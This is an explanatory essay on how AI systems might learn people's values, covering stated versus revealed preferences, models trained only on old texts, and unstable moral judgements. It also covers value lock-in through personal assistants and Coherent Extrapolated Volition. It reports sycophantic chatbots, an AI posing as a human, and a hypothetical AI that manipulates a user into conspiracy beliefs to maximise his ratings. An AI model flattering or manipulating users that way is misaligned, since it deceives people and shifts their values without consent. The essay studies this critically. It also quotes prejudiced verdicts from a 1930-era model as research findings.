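The donors' wishes are less clear. After seeing the analysis, 23 of them said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said they used it about the right amount, and 19 planned to ask for fewer verdicts. Only six leaned towards having a chatbot tell them what to do, while 22 leaned towards having it help them reach their own conclusions and 24 wanted an equal balance. A developer who saw only their messages could easily have concluded that people increasingly want verdicts.

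But the donors' answers may have been too flattering, because the researchers had described the two kinds of use as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would choose the first as their ideal. One donor said they let AI decide when they were under stress and preferred to work things out themselves when life was normal, which may be sensible. Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether asking for verdicts left anyone worse off.

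There is some evidence that a chatbot's behaviour affects what people ask it. In a three-week trial with 1,015 people, 5.4% of messages to a sycophantic chatbot asked for a verdict or decision, compared with 4.4% for a balanced chatbot and 5.5% for one that challenged people, so flattery can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, 520 people discussed a decision they faced. Those who knew they were talking to an AI used it as an oracle in 20.0% of their messages, compared with 11.1% for those who thought they were talking to another person. The AI that posed as a person also behaved differently, which may account for part of the gap. Still, a record of what people ask an AI may be a poor guide to what they would ask a friend.

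### Clicks, ratings and sentences

Clicks do carry information about what people want. Overall, Twitter's users slightly preferred the tweets that its feed chose for them, though they disliked the political tweets it chose. Gorman and Armstrong recount that Netflix once offered a prize for predicting customers' film ratings, but eventually found customers' behaviour more useful for its business than their ratings. A company's business goals differ from its customers' wishes, but it would struggle to keep customers if nobody enjoyed its service. Morewedge and colleagues accept that behaviour can reveal preferences people didn't know they had, and that people enjoy many of the recommendations they get.

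What people say they want can also be idealised. Someone who adds a three-hour documentary to her list every month and never watches one may lack self-control, or she may like to think of herself as a person who watches documentaries. In the second case, a service that followed her list would show her films she didn't enjoy. The list is better evidence of what she wants if she regrets what she watched instead.

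Sentences can be much more informative than clicks or ratings. Suppose a woman has watched three films about free divers. She might like the sea, extreme sports or stories about people in danger, and it could take dozens more choices to find out which. She could settle it by writing "I love anything set underwater, but I hate watching people get hurt." Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) argue in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* that people form preferences about the features of things rather than the things themselves, and that a click doesn't show which feature mattered.

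In 2023 *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* noted that very few controlled studies had compared written preferences with the usual records of what people chose. Cruz and colleagues have since compared predictions based on records of people's interactions with items, written profiles of their tastes, and tables of features that a language model extracted from the profiles. When there was little history, predictions from text were substantially better than those from collaborative filtering, the standard method of recommending what people with similar histories chose. They remained competitive as the histories grew. The tables kept most of the useful information in the text. A short description can therefore substitute for many clicks, especially for a new user. The best predictions came from combining all three sources, so Cruz and colleagues' results give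 developers no reason to discard the clicks.

These are still predictions, and predicting which film someone will pick is easier than knowing whether she will be glad she picked it. But people can also use language to say how they want a system to treat their behaviour. The smoker could tell her feed, "Don't show me anything about cigarettes, even if I click on it." No pattern of clicks could express that clearly. She could try to train the feed by never clicking on cigarettes, but she wants it to hide them so that she doesn't need that self-control.

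Some researchers are building feeds that accept such instructions. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes a method for steering a recommender with plain-language requests, such as "I want content that helps me learn about other perspectives". It aims to let people act on considered or aspirational preferences that their past engagement doesn't show. A feed that followed the smoker's request would still need rules for how long to follow it and what to do if she typed the opposite request late at night.

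## Language models trained only on old texts

If a woman's sentences reveal more about what she wants than her clicks do, a society's writings, which language models already learn from, might reveal what it values. But values change, so a model could learn a society's values accurately and still be a poor guide for later generations. Since nobody can check today's models against the values of 2120, researchers can instead train a model only on texts from before, say, 1931 and compare its moral judgments with those people make now.

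Owain Evans calls language models trained only on old texts "vintage" in his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest, talkie-1930. It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The team chose that cutoff because later works are still under copyright in the United States.

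In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, a smaller model with an earlier cut-off. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. Similar models exist for other languages, such as the one for Classical Chinese in *Lüshi-1840* (2026).

Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 would be much cheaper than training one only on old texts, but the modern model's training data includes what happened after 1930. Modern models also imitate old prose poorly. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that showing a modern model samples of old prose did not make it write in the style of the period. Further training on old prose produced imitations that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell them from genuine period writing.

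### How the present gets in

Keeping later knowledge out of the training texts is difficult. Old books have to be transcribed from paper, and when talkie's developers tried modern AI transcription, it sometimes inserted modern facts. Older transcription software doesn't do this, but it makes so many mistakes that a model trained on its raw output learned only about 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the output raised this to about 70%.

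Later editions of old books also include new introductions and footnotes, and libraries record some dates wrongly. Nick Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version of talkie still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The current version contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

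Later text also leaked into TypewriterLM's training data, although its developers removed library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions. The model gave answers about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to journals and other series that began before 1913. The library's records listed the year each series started, so later volumes got past the filter.

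When the same team tested several old-text models on events after their cut-offs, the chat version of talkie scored 0.9% by a lenient standard, and the versions of TypewriterLM scored between 0.3% and 0.6%. These low scores are only partly reassuring, because the models also missed many earlier events. By the same standard, talkie scored 53.3% on events before its cut-off, and no version of TypewriterLM scored above 20.5%.

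If a fact from a later period leaks into the training data, a researcher can recognise it by its date. Luo and colleagues warn that leaked values would be much harder to detect. A model accidentally trained on a 1960s book about civil rights might condemn racial segregation, and a researcher might mistakenly think it had derived that view from Victorian books.

Another problem arises in fine-tuning, the further training that teaches a model to answer questions rather than merely continue text. Developers usually fine-tune on examples written by living people or modern AIs, which can teach the model modern ideas. To avoid this, Nick Levine and colleagues took talkie's first examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie to give more answers like those Claude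 rated highly. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. Finally, they trained talkie on its conversations with another modern model.

The developers accept that this made talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After this process, an earlier version answered in lists, like a web article. The judge rated how well talkie followed instructions, not its morals, but the judge's preferences could still have modernised talkie's moral views without anyone intending it.

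Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM's fine-tuning examples. Every answer uses only words from an old source passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". But a modern AI, Claude Opus, wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and an AI judge helped choose which examples to keep, so modern wording and taste could still get into the data.

Leaked modern text and modern judges both push a model towards present-day values. So if talkie defends a modern moral view, that is weak evidence that anyone could have derived the view from texts written before 1931. Neither influence can explain any old-fashioned views it defends.

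### Moral verdicts from 1930

The most obvious moral lesson these models learn from old texts is prejudice. For *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three small models on 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. He gave two of them the opening words "The Jewish question in Galicia", a phrase of the period. One continued with the antisemitic stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The other imitated a demographic report and made up inconsistent numbers, counting 700,000 foreign Jews in the province but, three lines away, giving its total Jewish population as 82,000.

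That prompt invited prejudice, so Kocur also tried 2,577 openings that mentioned no group. His largest model mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group in 320 of its continuations, about 12%. He read 32 of these himself and judged three to be prejudiced. If the other 288 were similar, about 1% of all continuations would be prejudiced, but three cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Kocur also asked five modern AI models to judge an earlier selection of the passages. The harshest found 6.3 times as much prejudice as the most lenient, so the choice of judge could easily determine the result of a test like this.

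Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked talkie for moral verdicts more directly in *Time Machine Experiments*. They turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences, each of which had to be completed with a judgement and a reason. The topics included contraception, the death penalty, interracial marriage, women in high political office, and a married woman taking a paid job although her husband can support the household. Talkie and GPT-5.5, a modern model from OpenAI, took opposite sides on ten of the 12.

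Talkie called the death penalty for murder "justifiable", saying that no punishment for such a dreadful crime could be too severe. It also called spanking a misbehaving child justifiable, "because it prevents him from doing worse". It called a marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

The researchers chose contested topics, so 10 out of 12 doesn't measure how far the two models disagree about morality in general. The method also made both models look more decided than they were. The researchers sampled each answer 25 times and generally used the most common position, although talkie was divided about spanking and euthanasia. GPT-5.5 declined to take a side in nearly a third of the first samples, so they made it choose one.

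They then tested how talking to talkie affected people. They randomly assigned 240 adults in the United States and Britain to talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and guess its verdicts. Before and after, participants rated how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. Most people think that morals have declined, and both groups initially rated people 100 years ago higher than people today. After participants talked to talkie, their average rating of people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66. Among those who talked to GPT-5.5, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Neither group significantly changed its rating of people today.

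Participants often asked talkie about women, race and homosexuality, and some pointed out that its answers supported equality in the abstract but not for particular groups. Most who described their reactions said their own values hadn't changed. One wondered "what we believe now that future generations will find shocking". Because the conversations focused on subjects where attitudes have changed most, they may have led participants to underestimate how much people in 1930 valued kindness and honesty.

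Yakura and colleagues warn that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people of the time believed. They describe the model as an extension of what some people wrote and others preserved. They could compare talkie's verdict with an old Gallup poll on eight of the 12 questions, and talkie matched the majority on five. The comparison is rough because Gallup began polling in 1935 and asked some of the questions decades later.

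Measuring the probabilities that talkie gives to different answers may be more informative than talking to it. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Talkie was the best of the open models at giving authentic answers from the period a higher probability than false or anachronistic ones. But when models wrote their own answers, those trained only on old texts did worse than commercial models. Probabilities would also reveal minority opinions. If a model gave "wrong" a probability of 70% and "right" 30%, a researcher who recorded only its most common answer would miss the second view.

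### Three limits of a historical record

Even a perfect model of everything written before 1931 would have an incomplete picture of people's values, for three reasons.

The record depends on whose writing survives. Many American slave states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read or write, so slaveholders left far more writing about slavery than the people they enslaved did. Underwood and colleagues first picked books at random from a library collection, then looked for neglected points of view and included the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man. People building a large model can't choose every book this carefully. Harvard Library's collections supplied 97.7% of TypewriterLM's text, and a single institution digitised about four fifths of Kocur's text. Evans adds that what people preserve depends on what they care about, so later values affect the record even if no later text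 leaks into it.

A second limit is that a language model learns the common opinions of an age better than the rare ones, whether or not the common ones were right, because training rewards it for predicting text. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) estimated whether writers approved of something from the words that appeared near its name. In texts from around 1800, "slavery" was on the border of moral virtue, and its position shifted later. A model trained only on texts up to 1800 would have learned that slavery was roughly acceptable, because many of the people who wrote about it thought so.

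The third limit is that some situations had not yet arisen when the texts were written. A smoker in 1930 never had to weigh smoking against an established risk of lung cancer, so her diary couldn't show what she would have decided. When Kocur prompted his largest Polish model for the date the Berlin Wall fell, it gave 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, apparently taking the union for a dynastic one. The model fitted each unfamiliar thing to the nearest thing in its training texts, and a model might do the same with a new moral problem.

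Finding more old texts would help most with missing voices, though nobody can recover what people never had the chance to write. To correct for the dominance of some values, someone would have to decide which minority opinions deserve more weight, which is another normative assumption. There are no old texts about situations that nobody had faced.

### What the ancient Greeks should have asked for

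Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* imagines the ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. Most people today would be appalled by the result, and instructions based on present-day values might look just as bad in a million years. An AI that learned from the Greeks' writings instead of their orders would have much the same problem, as would one that learned from people's moral judgements today and then fixed them in place.

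Arbital suggests that the Greeks might have noticed that people change their minds and that their own views could be wrong. But they couldn't simply have told the machine to do what is right, because they would have had to specify what it should compute. Arbital instead proposes working out what people would want if they knew more and had considered more arguments.

One reply is that old texts also include criticism of their own time. Abolitionists published books and newspapers while slavery was still legal, and suffragists did so before women could vote. A model limited to texts from before 1850 could have been trained on both. Someone who wanted a better moral guide than the majority opinion of 1850 would have needed a way to recognise which of the existing arguments were good, but no later texts.

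This is a strong reply to the view that a record contains only the values that prevailed. It also fits how people's values changed, since reformers too had only the past to learn from. But it makes the task sound easier than it is, because we know which critics later generations agreed with. In 1913, a model that sided with reformers in general would have supported both suffragists and campaigners for the compulsory sterilisation of people they considered unfit.

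Yudkowsky illustrates the problem in *Archimedes's Chronophone*, which imagines a telephone to the ancient mathematician Archimedes. It transmits the caller's way of thinking instead of their words. If you recommend votes for women because your culture approves of them, Archimedes hears a recommendation of whatever his own culture approves of, such as rule by a virtuous tyrant. If you start with a belief in equality and then look for careful arguments to support it, he hears a careful defence of the privileges of wealthy landowners.

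Yudkowsky points out that somebody must have been the first to turn against slavery without already wanting to reach that conclusion. So a person can sometimes get from the old values to the new ones by thinking. An AI would have to copy that kind of thinking, but the abolitionists' books mostly contain arguments by people who had already made up their minds.

Talkie's answer about interracial marriage suggests that a model can repeat a prejudice even when the written record includes critics of it. By 1930, Black American writers had been attacking racial prejudice in print for generations, yet talkie's answer was still prejudiced. However, the researchers asked it only to complete a sentence with a short reason, so it had no chance to revise its answer.

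### Testing whether a model can get ahead of its time

Nick Levine and colleagues have suggested a similar test for inventions. They want to see whether a model trained on texts from before 1931 could arrive at the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, or at the ideas in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. Anyone could check the results, for example by testing whether the helicopter flies. A moral test has no equivalent check, because comparing the model's conclusions with later opinion assumes that later opinion is better.

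A convincing moral test would use a model trained only on texts from before the new view became common. No modern AI would have fine-tuned it or judged its answers. Researchers would record its initial verdicts, then ask it to look for inconsistencies, consider objections and reconsider, without hinting at the answer they hoped for. Talkie's inconsistency about equality would be a good starting point, although a model could resolve it either by extending equality to more people or by giving up the principle.

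The questions would have to include reforms that people later rejected as well as ones they accepted. Suppose a model trained only on texts up to 1913 initially gave answers opposing both votes for women and compulsory sterilisation. If its answers came to support both, it would only have learned to agree with reformers. If its answers came to support votes for women but still opposed compulsory sterilisation, and it did equally well on many other pairs of reforms, it would probably have found something in the old texts that distinguishes good moral arguments from bad ones.

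The researchers would also need to know whether the model had reached a view itself or repeated a critic it had read. They could remove the critics' writings and retrain it, but this would be difficult because the critics' opponents quoted and answered them. A series of models with later and later cut-offs would be easier to build. If the 1850 model's considered verdicts resembled the 1900 model's first answers, the 1850 model would have anticipated the change.

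A failure would be hard to interpret because these models are still weak. When Nick Levine and colleagues showed them examples of computer code, the only correct programs the models wrote were one line long or small changes to the examples. Such a model might miss a moral argument that a more capable one would find in the same texts. The team estimates that enough old text exists to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. Testing that model would be fairer, but it would still be far less capable than a superintelligence.

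*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) seems to be the closest anyone has come to running the experiment. To study moral change, the team further trained Meta's Llama 3 on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st, and used the resulting models as stand-ins for the people of each period. An AI then learned the stand-ins' preferences one century at a time. In one test, it scored higher the more closely its moral views resembled those of later centuries.

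Some versions of the AI followed the latest preferences, while others projected past changes forward. A version without projection scored highest at anticipating later values, with 31.7 against 31.3 for the best version with projection. Under a different training method, projecting was better, by 29.5 to 23.3. The researchers call these results exploratory.

Llama 3 was trained on modern texts before the historical ones, so the stand-ins for earlier centuries had already been exposed to later values. Qiu and colleagues also found that the stand-ins reflected historical trends only to a limited extent. And the test measures whether an AI can predict how values will change, not whether it can tell if they will improve. *The Narrowing Circle*, an essay that questions the idea of steady moral progress, says that Thomas Jefferson surely saw that slavery was coming to an end but lacked the courage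 to act on his convictions.

The essay also points out that moral concern has shrunk in some ways, since ancient societies cared a great deal about gods and graves. Researchers who look for a trend in old books disagree about its direction. *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals, and the environment* (Leach et al., 2023) found that concern for all three grew. *On the post-Enlightenment evolution of moral universalism* (Jetter, 2025) counted words in 15 million books and found that language expressing concern for everyone became markedly less common between 1800 and 2000. An AI that projected moral trends forward could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which words it counted.

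## Moral judgements that change over time

People's moral judgements can change within days as well as over centuries. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people the same moral questions repeatedly over about a week and examined how often their answers changed and how this affected AI models trained on those answers. Each question described two imaginary patients and asked which of them should get the only available kidney.

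Participants learned eight facts about each patient, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life the transplant would add, how long they had waited, how much they used to drink and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, in a new order each time so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes two smaller experiments of the same kind, with 30 and 82 participants and up to ten sessions.

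On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly every fact favoured one patient. In one such pair, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B only 10, but the other seven facts favoured B. People changed their answers more often when the facts were evenly split.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes were not just random, because people changed more often when they found a pair difficult or weighed more of the facts. This is weak evidence because the Boltzmann model of random errors also predicts more changes when two options are nearly equal. They also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and found that a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. This pattern is harder to explain by random errors around fixed values,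 but the correlation was only −0.12, and growing boredom could also have caused it.

The changes made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on two measures, how steady their answers were and how steady their fitted models were. Neural networks, each trained on one person's answers, had an average error rate 16 percentage points higher for people unsteady on both measures than for people steady on both. For the unsteady group, networks trained on a single session also tended to become less accurate the further ahead they predicted.

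### What an average hides

A person's answer to a moral question may change because of noise, a change of mind or a better understanding. In this invented example, three women see the same pair of patients twice in each of five sessions.

| Person | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 | Share choosing A | Why her answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | A, B | A, A | B, A | B, A | A, B | 60% | She finds the patients nearly equal and her attention wanders |
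| Ines | A, A | A, A | A, A | B, B | B, B | 60% | She has decided that past crimes shouldn't count |
| Ruth | A, A | A, A | A, A | B, B | B, B | 60% | She had misunderstood what "life years gained" meant |

An AI that averaged each woman's answers would conclude that all three slightly favour patient A. That is reasonable for Nora but wrong for Ines and Ruth, who would now both choose B. If the AI used only each woman's most recent answer, it would be right about Ines and Ruth, but it would also choose B for Nora, whose attention wandered when she gave her last answer.

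The order of the answers helps the AI distinguish Nora from the other two, but not Ines from Ruth, or either of them from a fourth woman who grew tired after the third session and started looking at only one of the eight facts. The AI should discard Ruth's early answers and the tired woman's late ones as mistakes. To decide whether to discard Ines's early answers too, it needs a normative assumption about whether her new view has more authority than her old one.

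Something similar happened in the experiment, where participants with steady answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case their early answers are the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later ones are. Keswani and colleagues conclude that even choices collected over time can't show which happened, and recommend asking people for their reasons. Research on digital twins uses test-retest consistency as a benchmark, which doesn't distinguish a change like Ines's from a slip.

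The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, so doctors might change their judgements less. People also probably change their moral views more over years than over a week.

### Assistants that remember what people used to value

When a society's values change, an AI that learned the old ones may hold back the change. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) imagines that the researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956 had created AI with the values of their time, and that people had used it as widely as they now use language models. Its continued use would have entrenched views that many people now find repressive. This is an example of value lock-in, in which one period's values become hard or impossible to change later.

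Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. The model has three main variables, which are easiest to picture as positions on a line. V is what a person values, M is her assistant's estimate of V, and E is the set of values that would serve her best in present conditions. E moves as technology and society change. At each step, V and M change as follows:

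change in V = w(E − V) + α(M − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here w is how fast she learns from experience, α is how strongly the assistant influences her, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its estimate. The full model also includes the influence of other people and some random exploration. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" because they assume that an assistant that closely follows its estimate of her values will influence her more.

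Because M is built from her past values, the assistant pulls her backwards whenever she is changing. If E moves at a steady speed, she ends up a fixed number of steps behind it:

lag = (1/w) × (1 + α/λ)

The table shows the lag when w is 0.05, the value in most of the simulations.

| Assistant | α | λ | Person's lag | Assistant's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 0 | 0.1 | 20 steps | 30 steps |
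| Moderate influence | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps | 50 steps |
| Strong influence | 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps | 130 steps |
| Moderate influence, faster updates | 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 steps | 26 steps |

In the first three rows, the assistant is always ten steps behind its user, no matter how far she is behind the world. If she judges the assistant by how well it fits her values, she will notice nothing wrong and keep using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. A sycophantic assistant makes the trap harder to escape because it hides even the ten-step gap.

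Lock-in is therefore most likely when the assistant has a strong influence (high α), updates slowly (low λ) and operates in a world that changes quickly. When the simulated world changed suddenly, recovery times rose sharply if α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. However, the equations imply that people always catch up eventually if the world then stays still, so this kind of lock-in is a long delay, and becomes permanent only if the assistant never updates. With λ at 0, α at 0.5 and w at 0.05, a person would move only one eleventh of the way from her old values to the ones that now fit.

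The delay can also spread to institutions. In an extended version of the model, laws and customs partly follow what people value, so when people change slowly, E does too. If institutions move towards people's values as fast as people learn, then even without AI influence, norms change at half the speed that outside conditions alone would produce. That fraction falls to a third with the moderate assistant in the table and to a seventh with the strong one.

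Tomašev and colleagues propose an adaptive assistant that reduces its influence when its user's values are far from E and restores it once they are close to it. In their simulation, reducing the influence wasn't enough, because the assistant's estimate stayed near the user's old values and later pulled her back towards them. They also had the assistant update its estimate faster. But the assistant would have to know E to follow this rule, and nobody knows how to measure which values suit the present. An assistant could update quickly without knowing E, but it would follow every lapse in Nora's attention.

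The model's main conclusion, that weaker influence is always better when conditions keep changing, also follows almost directly from its assumptions. The model's assistant can only pull people towards their past, whereas a real one might show them new arguments and speed up their learning. Values that fit present conditions are also not necessarily right. An abolitionist in a slave society would have fitted in badly, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting society is sometimes a moral necessity.

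### Opinions that come back as evidence

An AI that updates constantly can cause lock-in too, if people mistake their own opinions for independent evidence when the AI repeats them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of people all estimating the same quantity. Each person gathers evidence and tells the AI her opinion. The AI combines everyone's opinions and reports the result. Each person treats the report as new evidence, although it includes her own opinion, and becomes more confident. The AI then learns from her increased confidence, and the cycle repeats.

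Suppose a is the weight the AI gives each person's opinion and b is the weight each person gives the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group will fail to settle on the truth if

number of people × a × b > 1

and will reach it otherwise. With 100 people, weights of 0.1 are exactly on the boundary, and weights of 0.11 are already too high. In simulations just above the boundary, every group became confident of a false answer. This doesn't mean that every large group is doomed, since people may give each opinion less weight as the group grows. They may also check facts for themselves. The proof assumes that there is a true answer, which is disputable for some moral questions.

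The team also had 100 simulated people, each played by a language model, discuss four contested topics with an AI that had read all their views. One topic was whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, the group converged on a position near one extreme. The researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the AI and gave them no new evidence, which makes the result less alarming.

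Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 real users' conversations with ChatGPT models over a year, measuring the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in people's messages. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three model updates they could test. Over the whole year, though, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using GPT-3.5. When they followed heavy users individually, the estimated effect of updates was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two. They regard the evidence as preliminary because something else could have changed at the same time as the updates.

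Even a real loss of variety in moral opinion would not always be bad. Far fewer people defend slavery now than in 1800, and hardly anyone wants the old range of opinion back.

### Replacing the jury

Freedman proposes avoiding lock-in by continually replacing the people whose values guide the AI. The system learns a small model of each person's preferences, and a "jury" of these models votes on the AI's possible answers. Over time, new people answer a few questions and their models join the jury. The developer doesn't have to retrain the whole AI, an expense that might otherwise lead companies to put off updates.

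Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each had six numbers for how much they cared about values such as equality, authority and purity. Freedman chose the typical numbers for each century by hand, giving most of the 16th-century people strong respect for authority and most of the 21st-century people strong belief in equality. The system inferred these numbers from the simulated people's choices well enough to rank pairs of new answers correctly 86 to 91% of the time.

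The juries then considered whether women should have the same rights as men. The 16th-century jury chose the answer that heaven had set man over woman. The 20th-century jury favoured giving the vote to women who had earned it through war work, and the 21st-century jury favoured equal rights without conditions. A jury drawn equally from all three centuries usually chose the 16th-century answer under two voting rules and the 20th-century answer under two others. The data don't determine which jury or voting rule to use, so someone has to choose both.

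These results show how the method works, but they are weak evidence about the past. On witchcraft, the 20th-century jury usually chose an answer that Freedman had designed as a call for the authorities to root it out, which is not a convincing picture of 20th-century moral views.

Freedman suggests keeping the jury current by using only people recruited in the last few rounds. If a population's values move by at most δ per round, a jury from the last n rounds is out of date by at most (n − 1)δ/2 on average. If δ is 0.02, this limit is 0.1 for 11 rounds and 0.02 for three. But a jury from three rounds has fewer members, so chance affects it more. The same trade-off applies when an AI averages one person's answers, because using a long record smooths out Nora's noise but delays the effect of Ines's change of mind.

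### Following people in the wrong direction

A system that follows every change in people's values would also adopt changes for the worse. Freedman describes the jury method as "agnostic to the direction of time", which is why historical data can test it, but also why it would move from 21st-century values to 16th-century ones as readily as the reverse. When American states adopted compulsory sterilisation laws in the early 20th century, an AI that tracked the opinions behind those laws would have come to support them.

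Qiu and colleagues argued that an AI which merely follows people's values tends to reinforce the status quo. Their *ProgressGym* project, which used stand-ins for the people of each century, was an early attempt to do better. In one of its tests, the AI's answers also influenced the stand-ins, as a real AI's answers might influence its users. The best version that projected past changes forward scored 39.0, barely more than the 38.6 for the best version that only followed the stand-ins' values. As in the project's prediction test, the score measured resemblance to later centuries, not whether their values were better.

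An AI may also follow a change in someone's values that it caused. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to believe them if he did. Seeing the first one is worth −100 points to him. After that he believes them, and seeing each one is worth 100. An AI that maximised the sum of his ratings at each moment would be ahead by the third theory, and from the second onwards it would be giving him what he wanted.

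An AI that kept to Bob's original values, as in Hibbard's later design, would not convert him. But if he was already a believer when it learned his values, it would keep him a believer, even if he later began to doubt. Asking him again from time to time might not help, because a believer would ask it to continue.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's values should count, such as the values they have at the start, at the end, or would have had without the AI. Each either allowed influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be much use. For example, one approach lets the AI act only when every possible version of Bob would prefer the result to its doing nothing, so in his case it would do nothing.

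Researchers could detect how an AI assistant changes people's values by withholding it from a random group and comparing how the two groups' values change. This would become harder once nearly everyone used an assistant, because the people without one would still talk to people who had one. Carroll and colleagues also point out that an AI tied to the values people would have had without it could not help them improve on those values. Changing people is part of a teacher's or therapist's job, so an AI should not undo every change it causes.

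The argument for having an AI follow people's values is that it will change as they correct their mistakes, provided that it hasn't influenced them to keep their current values. Following slowly gives critics time to argue against a change, and some changes don't survive criticism. But a delay holds back good changes as much as bad ones, because the speed of a change doesn't show whether it is good.

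## Extrapolating people's wishes, or asking them

An AI that keeps to people's present values preserves their mistakes, but if it follows every change in those values, it will follow bad changes too. To do better, it needs information that a record of people's behaviour doesn't contain. It could try to work out what people would want if they thought about it properly, or it could ask them.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes working out what people would want if they knew more. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this and handed him box A would be following his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is for box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

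Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky wanted the first superintelligence to predict what people would want under better conditions and to act where their wishes agreed. Later generations would then not have to live under one period's ideals, as they would in the story of the ancient Greeks. He meant CEV only as a starting procedure. The superintelligence would form a rough estimate of what people wanted, then work out which AI, constitution or other arrangement they would want in place of CEV.

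### What the smoker would want if she knew more

Yudkowsky designed CEV for decisions about humanity's future, but the smoker's case illustrates what each of CEV's conditions involves.

The AI should consider what the smoker would want if she knew more. If she buys "light" cigarettes because she thinks they are easier on her lungs, it should work out what she would choose without that belief. It should also consider what she would want if she "thought faster", which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. In his example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find a simpler way after another week's thought. Similarly, the smoker keeps trying to quit by willpower while walking past the kiosk every evening. With more thought, she might take another route home.

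Another condition is that people should be more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve. He says he is protecting others, but his real reason is hatred, which he sincerely believes never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. By the same reasoning, if the smoker wishes she didn't crave cigarettes, the AI should give the craving little weight.

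This condition makes the biggest difference in her case, but it requires the most judgement. She may wish she worried less about money, and a version of her without that worry might give up the night shifts that pay for her mother's care. It isn't obvious that the AI should follow that version's wishes.

The AI should also imagine people growing up further together, because people influence each other's views. The smoker's views would change through arguments with her mother and conversations with friends who had quit.

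Even then, the AI might not get a clear answer. Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust the result:

- Spread is how much the possible outcomes differ. If some ways of thinking it through led the smoker to quit and others led her to carry on, the AI should leave the decision open.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. She might complain if her cigarettes arrived and complain if they didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her. She would readily agree that she wants to avoid lung cancer, but there might be other conclusions that she couldn't understand at all.

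People's wishes about the process count too. The smoker might want the AI to ignore her cravings, or not to predict her wishes at all.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need much better evidence for steering people towards something than for stopping them from doing something they would regret. If there were an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, he thought this would be a poor reason to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake that exists. He was still revising these rules when he published the essay, and wrote there that he might abandon CEV entirely in 2005.

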